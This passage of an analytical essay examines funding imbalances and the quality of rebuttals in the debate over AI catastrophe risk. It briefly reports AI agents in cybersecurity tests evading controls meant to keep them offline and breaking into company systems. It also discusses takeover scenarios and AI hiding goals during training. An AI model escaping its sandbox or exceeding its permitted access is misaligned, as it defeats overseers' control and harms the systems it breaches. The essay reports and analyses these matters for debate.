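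Funders and forums also share staff. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt notes that Oliver Habryka leads the team behind LessWrong and has helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Weiss-Blatt has tried to add up all the money, first getting $500 million or $883 million, depending on the data. She then raised these totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion by including $665 million for the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Her correction is in a post on X copied in *Test Information Space*. Coefficient Giving alone now expects to commit almost as much in one year as her lower total. These sums are still small compared with philanthropic spending on climate change, which Coefficient Giving puts at $9–15 billion in 2023.

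### Who pays the doubters?

Most doubters are paid to do other work. Universities employ Pinker, Bender and Melanie Mitchell, and Facebook employed LeCun when he argued with Russell and Bengio in 2019. Such jobs leave people free to criticize the argument for AI catastrophe, but seldom reward them for spending a year doing so. Foundations concerned with AI's present harms fund research on topics like biased software and surveillance. A researcher with a grant to study hiring algorithms has no reason to spend it on instrumental convergence.

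AI companies could easily afford to pay for rebuttals, but they spend most of their disclosed political money on influencing regulation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. Meta spent $7.1 million on federal lobbying of all kinds in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

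A lobbyist may be able to stop a bill by persuading legislators that it would eliminate jobs or help China, which doesn't require showing that AI can't cause extinction.

Not all of this money is spent opposing regulation. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists AI safety standards among the subjects it lobbied on. The AI industry also helped fund both sides of the regulation debate in the 2026 elections. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts spending by AI political groups at $79 million across 68 congressional seats. The largest network wanted light regulation, while a rival with significant backing from Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards. None of this spending pays for work on whether the argument for catastrophe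 is sound.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Two funders did offer money for rebuttals. In September 2022 the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for analysis that changed its views about AI. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the announcement, said one reason for the prizes was that he hoped to test some people's claim that experts could easily explain what is wrong with speculation about AI but can't be bothered.

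Beckstead put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15%, assuming that people develop artificial general intelligence by 2070. An essay that moved this estimate to 7% or 35% would win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. These terms favoured doubters, who could win with weaker evidence. For the smaller prize, a doubter's evidence had to divide the odds of catastrophe by 2.3, while a proponent's had to multiply them by 3.1. For the larger prize, the factors were 5.7 and 17.

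The fund also offered $200,000 for a critique good enough to become the standard one, and named earlier work by Hanson, Karnofsky and Garfinkel as examples of what might have qualified. It kept the final decision and didn't promise to read every entry. But a separate jury of superforecasters could recommend its own awards, in case critics doubted that a funder would admit to having wasted tens of millions of dollars.

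FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, before the deadline, and Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay. One reader of Beckstead's contest announcement had worried that if nobody won, the fund would take this as strong evidence that it was right. A prize that large would have made a lack of rebuttals more informative than usual, because it would have paid for the time a rebuttal takes. But a contest without a winner would still have been modest evidence at best, because entrants had only three months and had to persuade someone whose reasons they knew only in outline.

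Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, with six prizes worth $225,000 in total. Essays had to address either the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 or the chance that it would lead to catastrophe through loss of control. Open Philanthropy (2023) told entrants that its anonymous judges' estimates of the chance of such a catastrophe ranged from about 5% to 50%. Changing a judge's beliefs counted for two-thirds of the score, and clarifying concepts counted for the rest.

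All six winning essays in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest leaned towards less worry than the funder's view. Five were about the danger itself, and the sixth was about timing (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). In the essay on timing, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that investors don't expect AI to transform or destroy the world within 30 years, since either expectation should raise interest rates. That essay shared the top prize of $50,000 with one by Quintin Pope, who later wrote with Belrose the reply to counting arguments. Pope argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect an AI's abilities to suddenly outrun its good behaviour.

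Of the other winners, David Wheaton put the chance of AI systems hiding bad goals during training below 1% by default, and Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of a takeover from the frequency of comparable events. Michael Cohen argued that systems trained only to imitate people are probably safe. Alex Bates argued that properly accounting for uncertainty about each step makes a low-risk world more likely than the usual estimates suggest.

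Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament that it considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI. In that tournament, superforecasters badly underestimated AI's chances at the Mathematical Olympiad.

The contest shows that a funder worried about AI would reward careful arguments that the risk is lower, and that people could write them. It is weaker evidence about the balance of good arguments, because the judges were looking for challenges to their own views. They also didn't endorse everything in the winning essays, and their estimates apparently changed little.

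The contest was also unlikely to attract busy outsiders. It received 135 entries, so the average entry earned $1,667, which is poor pay for weeks of an AI researcher's work. Pope and Cohen were already working on AI safety.

### Did money create the concern?

Some critics think the funding explains much more than the number of essays. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by a few billionaires. His evidence in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) includes a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

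The poll is weak evidence for this, because the two countries differ in many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not extinction. Weiss-Blatt's first total excludes grants for work on near-term problems such as jobs and bias. If Adelstein is right, the donors she describes could have caused the public's worries only if their money made people worry about problems other than the ones it was spent on.

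Weiss-Blatt makes a better case about the organizations that warn of extinction. She calls them an "inflated ecosystem" built from the top down, and in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* she attributes the spread of hundreds of groups to three donors: Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the FTX founder later convicted of fraud. She also points out in Techdirt's *2023*, a review of what she calls the year of AI panic, that Open Philanthropy provided over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funding. The center organized the extinction statement of May 2023. The statement might not have happened without that money, but the money alone can't explain why so many scientists with established careers signed it.

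The order of events also counts against the idea that money created the belief. Some of the best evidence comes from Weiss-Blatt's article, which was meant to show that effective altruists hid their real priorities behind malaria nets. She quotes William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, writing in 2012 that global poverty was "dwarfed by existential risk mitigation" for anyone who took the arguments seriously. Open Philanthropy didn't make AI safety a priority until 2016. If the movement's leaders were concealing a belief in 2012, they held it before most of the money arrived. Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, had publicly criticized Yudkowsky's institute before he changed his mind.

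Others reply to Sacks that people who wanted money would build AI instead of warning about it. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to budget for higher salaries so they can compete for talented people, which suggests that other employers pay more. This is a good answer to the accusation that safety researchers are motivated by money. But it doesn't explain much about the written debate, because companies that pay engineers high salaries aren't paying them to write rebuttals.

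The donors' interests are mixed too. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so they could profit from AI while funding people who worry about it. Their opponents suspect them of wanting rules that would favour Anthropic over its rivals, but an investor in an AI company also has a reason not to frighten its customers.

Money can create an imbalance in what gets written without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 50 people who believe the argument and 50 who doubt it each write one essay in their spare time. If a funder then pays ten of the believers to work full time, and each of those ten writes ten essays instead of one, the believers produce 140 essays to the doubters' 50. Grants may also keep some people in the debate who would otherwise have left.

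### The missing institute

Sempere, the forecaster who was uneasy about very high estimates of the danger, noted in his exchange with Rob Bensinger that Bensinger worked in "research communications" at MIRI. No "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute", he said, was paying anyone to say Bensinger was wrong. Bensinger pointed to a post in which he had argued against being maximally pessimistic about AI. Someone else replied that one post counted for little compared with everything MIRI had written about the danger.

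Bensinger also denied that MIRI existed to make people pessimistic. He compared it with Bostrom's institute in Oxford, whose researchers looked at many possible dangers and decided that some, such as asteroids, weren't very important. If they had reached a different conclusion about AI, they would have worked on something else. That is plausible for the Oxford institute, but MIRI by then worked on little except AI and could not have switched subjects as easily.

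Bensinger's better evidence was a case in which pessimism about AI cost MIRI money. By his account, the investor Peter Thiel, MIRI's first big donor, supported the institute because he thought its founders were optimists about technology, and stopped within a few years because they had become too gloomy.

Bensinger thought that most incentives outside the community favour playing the risk down. Academics have trouble publishing on the subject in leading journals, so it is easiest for them to ignore it. Machine learning researchers can sound moderate by admitting small risks and denying large ones. He thought journalists were an exception, because frightening stories attract readers. He also conceded that by 2023 the big funders were worried, which gave people in effective altruism financial and social reasons to sound worried too, though not as worried as MIRI.

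Companies' incentives explain why there might be many brief reassurances about AI but few careful arguments for them. A company that wants the public to feel safe gains nothing from a 50-page paper on whether its products might kill everyone, even if the paper concludes that they won't.

But Bensinger suspected another reason for researchers' silence. People enjoy mocking views they think are crazy, so he would expect machine learning researchers to use a simple and powerful rebuttal if they had one. Their silence is reasonable evidence against a simple flaw that any colleague could see at once, but much weaker evidence against one that would take months to explain, and nobody is paying doubters to find that kind.

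Money therefore probably had little to do with why the early proponents believed the argument, but it probably explains a good deal of why their side has since written so much more than the other side.

### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

A historian could test whether belief came before money by comparing when each author first wrote about AI risk with when they got their first grant or safety job. For the earliest proponents, the writing mostly came first. The comparison would be more informative for people who joined after 2016, when newcomers could expect to find paid work in the field.

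Another test is what people do when funding stops. The collapse of FTX is an imperfect natural experiment. The EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022) collects dated entries that someone could count before and after the bankruptcy. But Open Philanthropy's replacement contest accepted work published as early as 23 September 2022, the day the Future Fund announced its prize, partly so that entrants wouldn't waste what they had started. People who kept writing after the collapse may therefore have been hoping for the new prize.

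A fall in the value of OpenAI and Anthropic shares could provide a larger experiment. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that the next wave of donations is likely to come from those shares, so a fall would leave less money for safety work. If authors then wrote less but stayed just as worried, that would suggest that the money had paid for their time but had not shaped their opinions. The test would be imperfect, because bad news about AI companies might also give people good reasons to expect slower progress.

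The best way to test whether grants make people believe AI is dangerous would be to compare applicants who barely won a grant with those who barely missed one, since the two groups should start out with similar views. If grants do have this effect, the winners' estimates of the danger should rise relative to the others' over the following years. If grants only pay people who already believe it to write, the winners should publish more while both groups stay about equally worried. A researcher could start with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which already publishes recommendations for grants beyond what Tallinn agreed to pay for.

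## Has the supply of rebuttals changed since 2023?

Critics reply to the argument for AI catastrophe far more often than they did before the extinction statement of May 2023, but most of the new replies are short, and few identify which step of the argument is wrong. Hardly anyone pays critics to refute the argument, but since 2023 they have had political reasons to reply. Legislators have begun to act on the argument, so a researcher who ignores it may end up working under laws based on it.

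### Laws gave critics a reason to answer

In the same month as the statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned the US Senate about what could happen if AI went wrong, as Geudens (2026) recalls in *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'*. That December, Andrew Ng told a Senate forum that large companies were exaggerating the danger to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century at about one in 10 million, according to Constantin (2026) in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. The median answer AI researchers had given AI Impacts a few weeks earlier was 500,000 times higher.

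In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Ng and Yann LeCun opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because it might burden the state's AI companies, and because smaller models it didn't cover could prove just as dangerous. Neither reason implies that the argument for catastrophe is wrong. Critics had a strong motive to defeat the bill, but they didn't need to write a careful rebuttal to do so.

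The dispute then moved to who should make the rules. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and in September California adopted a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. Both sides argued mainly about costs, competition with China and the powers of the states.

In the autumn of 2026, by contrast, extinction itself became the subject. In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, partly because of incidents like this one, and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed with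 him and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Coxon's post had 70 million views within a day, PBS News Hour reported, and 150 million by the following week.

Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies slow their most advanced research. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) highlights his admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. Three senators who had disagreed about AI backed the same safety bill, according to *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026). In a 9 September poll of about 2,300 people, 64% thought it likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival.

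People who thought all this was a mistake now had an obvious reason to explain why, and many invitations to do so publicly. In *Sam Altman says trust me*, Marcus (2026) mentions that the BBC played him clips of Altman and others and then let him rebut them.

### Three popular arguments against worrying

The most systematic academic study of the new replies appeared in January 2025. Swoboda and colleagues had noticed that scepticism had received little rigorous treatment in journals. They collected the arguments that critics were making in the media and rewrote three of the most popular as numbered premises and conclusions, without trying to reproduce any one critic's exact position.

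They call the first the Distraction Argument, which holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation and biased decisions. Such talk supposedly does this in four ways: it attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it was real, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it took attention from present harms.

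Swoboda and colleagues found little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explained this more simply than talk of extinction did. As for politicians, Newsom had signed bills on deepfakes in the same month he vetoed SB 1047. They conceded that some trade-offs are possible. For instance, a regulator worried about bias might concentrate on cleaning up training data, which would do little to prevent a takeover.

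The Argument from Human Frailty starts from the premise that AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, unwise or malicious. Since we already have good reasons to guard against those failings, the argument goes, we have little need to study takeovers by superintelligent machines. Swoboda and colleagues answer that we may have to study takeovers to learn which failings matter most. They also suggest that several research groups could each act sensibly and still create a danger together. A defender could call that a human failing too, but if every accident counts as a human failing, the premise becomes trivial and gives no guidance.

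According to the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, people would have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. Steven Pinker's version, the shortest, is that people can choose not to build one. Four AI researchers, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, gave a longer version in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023. They argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, so it would have reason to keep them alive until machines ran the whole economy. Reaching that point would take a long time, and people could change course at many stages.

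Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to turn it off. They think stopping before anyone builds one is more promising, but doubt that people would recognize when to stop or agree to do it. In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause for six months, and none did.

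Their answer to the later checkpoints is weaker than it looks. They define a superintelligence as far better than people at virtually everything, including persuasion and planning, and then infer that it could get past any obstacle. But Grace's outline requires only systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and such a system might well depend on people for chips and power for years. Their reply to the *Noema* article should have explained how an AI would get through those years.

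One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, worked for the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter. This connection matters because all three verdicts went against the critics. Readers can still check the reasoning, since the paper gives each premise and the objection to it.

The choice of arguments may be the most revealing part of the study, because two of the three most popular replies in the media didn't contradict the AI risk argument. Even if every step of that argument were true, talk of extinction could still distract from present harms, and human failings could still be the best thing to work on.

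### Replies in the autumn of 2026

Ten replies published between September and November 2026 give a fair idea of what critics said after Coxon resigned. Most appeared in well-known outlets, so they may not represent the many posts that few people read.

Marcus wrote one of the best rebuttals two days after the resignation. He doesn't think machines are trying to take over the world, but he grants for the sake of argument that they are, that they are superintelligent and that nobody can unplug them. He then asks how they would kill every human being, and complains that he has never seen proponents give a sophisticated answer. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt, but finds its account of the extinction unconvincing. He also thinks proponents know nothing about how wars work.

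Critics before 2023 seldom examined this step, so Marcus's reply is a real addition. His view is also much firmer than it was days after the 2023 statement, when he told reporters, "Extinction? I don't know" (Taipei Times, 2023). But his objection doesn't apply to an AI that takes power and leaves most people alive, and the AI risk argument covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. He also spends several paragraphs on a different complaint, that warnings of doom have made AI companies richer.

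In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Carl Franzen (2026), a journalist who acknowledges having no research background, argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. If he is wrong, he says, people could fight back with equally powerful AIs on their side. The first claim is one of the oldest objections to the argument for AI catastrophe, and the usual answer is that a machine can understand what people value without caring about it. The second is better and resembles Barak and Edelman's point that people would have their own AI tools. But it assumes that someone has already worked out how to make very powerful AIs reliably loyal, which proponents of the argument say nobody has done.

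In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Ball says the real counterargument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing", which he thinks the AI industry has controlled for years. He doesn't reject any premise of the argument for catastrophe. He fairly complains that journalists mostly assumed Coxon and Hubinger must be right about extinction because they build AI. But everything he says about the industry could be true whether or not superhuman systems would have bad goals.

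### What the computer scientists said

The AI researchers who replied were less careful than Marcus. LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about the break-ins. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." LeCun blamed OpenAI for building leaky test environments.

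This is a reasonable account of how the agents got out, but it's a poor objection to the AI risk argument. Stuart Russell and others have long worried about machines that do exactly what people ask for in ways nobody wanted. Anthropic had also become less inclined to blame the test environment alone. In July it described three break-ins by its Claude models as mainly operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth, it concluded that faulty test setups had given the models an opening, but that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to use it. In 2019 LeCun and Russell had at least established that they disagreed about whether designers could specify adequate safeguards. LeCun didn't develop that disagreement in his 2026 interview, and he spent much of it on effective altruism and Amodei, whom he called "deluded".

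Ng called the warnings "much more science fiction than science", and Constantin notes that his wording had hardly changed since 2023. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, was interviewed for *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026). He takes AI agents more seriously than chatbots, which he compares to a dog that can bark but not bite. He dismissed the fear that machines will "come alive", realize that people are exploiting them and rise up, but none of the three steps in Grace's outline requires a machine to come alive or resent anyone.

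In some ways these replies are worse than one from ten years earlier. In a talk published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski set out the premises of Bostrom's argument before disputing them. This is the talk with the joking names that Yampolskiy declined to describe. LeCun, Ng and Kaplan know far more about AI than Cegłowski did, but they were answering reporters' questions, and an interview is a bad place to go through premises.

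Security specialists mostly avoided the question of extinction. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security failures. He wouldn't predict the future, but he thought better security was a more achievable first step than alignment. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, argued more specifically that hackers can't reach the systems that run nuclear power plants through the internet, because operators keep those systems physically separate from it. That is relevant to whether an AI could seize power, but it is only a partial answer, because the Stuxnet worm reached an isolated Iranian nuclear facility before 2010, probably on a USB stick.

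The most thorough reply came from someone writing under the name Arepo, who says they are not an expert and had recently spent 200 to 300 hours studying technical work on AI safety. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) attacks only the premise named in the title, arguing that proponents never defined the thesis clearly enough for it to predict much, that on the best reading it predicts AI behaviour poorly, and that sweeping predictions made before there was any evidence have usually failed. A proponent could answer that one part of the thesis is clear, since a system can't pursue a goal after someone has switched it off. Arepo posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, where the people most likely to disagree would read it, so it is closer to an insider critique than an outside rebuttal.

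| Reply | Writer or speaker | What it rejects | The four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Cognitive scientist | That a hostile superintelligence could kill everyone | Passes most |
| The Daily Wire | Conservative commentator | That AI could reach critical infrastructure, and the motives of people who warn about it | Gives a reason, but for one scenario |
| Dinaburg, in Hall | Security researcher | No premise; he would start with security | Not a rebuttal |
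| Ng, in Constantin | Machine learning researcher | The motives of companies | Fails most |
| Franzen | Journalist | That AI's goals would be bad, and that AI would win | Passes in part |
| LeCun, in Forlini | Machine learning researcher | That the break-ins are a sign of danger | Gives a reason but doesn't state the argument |
| Ball | Science writer | The framing, and the industry's motives | Fails most |
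| Kaplan, in Lehmann | Computer scientist | That machines will come alive and rebel | States a weak version |
| Arepo | Self-described non-expert | Instrumental convergence | Passes all four, or nearly |
| Pinker | Psychologist | Several premises, in a long exchange with Alexander | Long enough to need separate treatment |

### Are the warnings a marketing campaign?

Many critics tried to explain why people issued such warnings. In June the computer scientist Cal Newport had accused AI leaders of "doom trolling" (Amanpour and Company, *Doom Trolling*, 2026). Tenbarge's *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (2026) described a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Ng thought companies wanted publicity and favourable rules.

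Critics disagree about this explanation. LeCun called the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and attributed them to paranoia among people who sincerely believe them. He and Ng could both be right only if different executives have different motives.

In October, Alexander answered critics who suspected a plot. He pointed out that AI experts without ties to the big companies are worried too, and that several company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies. The second point is strong evidence that those leaders believe what they say. Their companies could still benefit, since a sincere warning can help sell a product or keep out competitors.

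Motives matter much less for an argument whose steps anyone can examine than for a claim people have to take on trust, as most viewers had to take Coxon's report of what his colleagues believed. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), an academic reply to Yudkowsky and Soares and to "AI 2027", describes the belief in extinction as inflated by an investment bubble and as mainly an ideological distraction from the concentration of computing power in a few companies. Even if that is why the belief has spread, it could still be true.

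### Objections that progress has removed

Many of the objections common before 2023, including those of Etzioni, Brooks, Mitchell and Chollet, relied on claims about what AI couldn't do. None of the replies from September and October depends mainly on such a claim. Marcus, who has criticized the abilities of language models for years, accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually.

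The break-ins have weakened another objection, raised by several of Gates's interviewees, that current systems gave no examples of the danger. AI agents have now escaped test environments and done damage, and critics have to explain why these incidents are not early signs of something worse. LeCun and Dinaburg both offered explanations. This debate is more useful than one about whether such incidents could happen, because investigators can examine the agents' records and test competing accounts of what went wrong.

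AI progress has barely weakened other objections. Better models don't settle whether a system's goals would be bad enough to matter, or whether governments and armies could defeat it. The argument in *Noema* about chips and electricity also holds for now, because people still build and run the factories and power stations. It would no longer hold if robots took over most of that work.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments on both sides into premises, reconstructs two objections by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that don't depend on what current systems can do. He holds that the AI risk argument is unfalsifiable, and that it is contradictory because it requires machines clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to follow a rule blindly. The argument isn't contradictory, because a machine can be very good at pursuing a goal that its designers specified badly.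 The claim that it is unfalsifiable has become harder to defend, since researchers can now test some steps of the argument on real agents, but nobody can yet test whether a superhuman system would win.

### Many more replies and a few more good ones

Critics have clearly produced more replies since 2023, though nobody has counted them. Seven well-known replies represent the fourteen years before 2023 fairly well, while ten were easy to find from a few months of 2026.

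The growth is much smaller in academic work. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) includes a survey, only a few sentences long, of critiques of the intelligence explosion and of catastrophic AI risk arguments. Only two of the sceptical works it cites appeared after the extinction statement: David Thorstad's paper against the singularity hypothesis, and a 2025 paper by Nicholas Agar and Murilo Vilaça on how charismatic stories of extinction distort public attention. The survey leaves out a good deal, but it would probably have cited more recent papers if journals had published a large number of them.

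The quality of rebuttals has improved a little. Among those by outsiders, only Hanson's side of his debate with Yudkowsky, and perhaps Barak and Edelman's essay, passed all four tests before 2023. The best candidates since then include Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's attack on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Marcus's work and the *Noema* article come fairly close. Outsiders have produced perhaps twice as many good replies in a quarter of the time, though the earlier number was very low. Critics have also begun to examine whether AI could really defeat people.

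### What silence and replies now tell a reader

When experts have stronger reasons to reply, their silence is stronger evidence that an argument is sound, and a reply is weaker evidence that it is flawed. Suppose experts once answered 30% of flawed arguments and 10% of sound ones. After the stakes rise, they answer 90% of flawed arguments and 80% of sound ones, because many now dislike the conclusion enough to attack the argument whatever its merits. For a reader who starts with even odds that the argument is flawed, a reply used to raise that probability to 75% but now raises it only to about 53%. Silence used to lower it to about 44% and now lowers it to about 33%.

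| Experts' reasons to reply | Flawed arguments answered | Sound arguments answered | Chance the argument is flawed, after a reply | Chance the argument is flawed, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |
| Strong | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |

In the first period, a reply was strong evidence of a flaw, since few people would bother to attack a sound argument. In the second, the mere existence of a reply is almost no evidence of a flaw. The absence of a reply, however, is now stronger evidence that the argument is sound. It lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to 33%, compared with 44% in the first period.

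Dismissals and careful rebuttals now belong in separate rows of this table. A dismissal takes an hour and can put its author on television, so in 2026 critics would have produced plenty of them whether or not the argument for catastrophe was sound. Readers can therefore mostly ignore how many there are. The exceptions are replies that go against their author's interests or politics. Marcus, for example, doubts that AI will cause extinction but still wants the government to regulate it (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026), so his reply is hard to dismiss as an attempt to protect AI companies.

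A careful rebuttal still takes months, but its author can now expect a large audience and perhaps some influence on the law. So the scarcity of such rebuttals since 2023 is somewhat better evidence for the argument than the same scarcity was in 2015. That evidence is still much weaker than the second row suggests, because opponents of regulation can win by talking about cost or China, without saying which premise is false. For example, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued against Amodei's slowdown, his advice was to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

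It is also too early to conclude much from the response to Coxon and Amodei. A researcher who began a serious paper in September 2026 might publish it in the summer of 2027, and a journal might take another year to review it. If machine learning researchers have still offered only interviews by the end of 2028, their lack of a careful reply will be much harder to explain.

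## What happens when critics do answer at length?

Most critics who spoke up in the autumn of 2026, such as Jerry Kaplan in his interview with Lehmann, stated their views only once. In a few cases, critics and proponents answered each other over several rounds, or argued under rules that researchers had set. Hardly anyone changed sides, but some participants identified fairly precisely what they disagreed about.

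### A challenge to a duel

Steven Pinker has criticized stories of AI catastrophe since his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In a comment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that proponents start with a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another". On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander, one of the writers of "AI 2027", wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position against someone who would push back.

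Six days later, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined a formal debate with an audience vote. He thought it would reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs, and that the vote would depend on who came to watch. He had taken part in only one such debate, and observers had not found it edifying. He saw more value in bets on predictions that someone could check.

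Alexander replied on 6 October. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, and admitted he had wanted one to watch Pinker squirm. He promised to answer the four arguments in Pinker's letter before attacking Pinker's honour. Pinker then wrote a far longer essay, published on 23 November. So the refusal to debate led to more careful writing than a debate would have, though the challenge probably helped provoke it.

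### Is intelligence one thing that can keep growing?

One of Pinker's arguments recurs throughout the exchange and predates the challenge. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* appeared in June 2022 on the blog of Aaronson, a computer scientist. It is part of a larger discussion among several people about whether bigger versions of GPT-3, the language model of the day, would eventually do all the intellectual work people do. According to Aaronson, he and Alexander were more impressed by the model's abilities, while Pinker, Gary Marcus and two others were more impressed by its blunders.

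In one blunder, the model could not reliably count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and added another. Alexander correctly predicted that bigger models would stop making such mistakes, while Pinker guessed that they would not. Some readers of the same post on the Alignment Forum complained instead that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence. He still wrote as if proponents expected machines to develop an "alpha-male lust for domination".

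In his September letter, Pinker accused proponents of treating intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals, through dull and then clever people, to AI and finally omniscience. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others, is limited by what it knows, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander answered that his argument doesn't require anything so grand. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point models will become more intelligent than people. He expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no good reason to think it will do so just below human ability. He reminded Pinker that in 2023 Pinker had doubted AI would improve exponentially, and had pointed out that models couldn't work out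 that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. Alexander wrote that an internal OpenAI model had since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

He also gave evidence that abilities tend to occur together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern the general factor, or *g*, and Pinker himself has written about it. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. The AI models that are best at translation are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in those skills.

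This answers Pinker's claim that intelligence is a collection of separate talents, but it doesn't quite establish that AI will surpass people. Suppose an older model scores 20 in mathematics and 10 in running a business, a newer model scores 90 and 40, and a person scores 50 and 70. The newer model beats the older one at both, so we can call it more intelligent without a single scale. But the person is still better than the newer model at business. If both scores keep rising, a later model with 99 and 75 will beat the person at both. Alexander's argument therefore depends on progress continuing in every ability that matters for gaining power, including those that are hard to practise on a computer, but not on intelligence being a single quantity.

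Pinker's remark about observation and experiment is more useful here than his remark about mechanisms. Engines are mechanisms too, and we can still compare them by their power. But some knowledge takes time to collect, however clever the collector is. In *The Problem*, a statement of the case for catastrophe first published on MIRI's website, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that nothing stops AI at the human level. They point to the board game Go, in which programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Go is a good example of how fast a machine can pass people, but a program can learn Go by playing millions of games against itself, and it can't learn how an army will react to a coup that way.

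The need for evidence limits people as well as machines, so it doesn't prevent machines from surpassing people. It is a reason to expect machines to gain power slowly, and to doubt the "perfect omniscience" that Pinker attributes to his opponents. But Alexander had not claimed omniscience, and Grace's outline doesn't require it.

### What the long essay added

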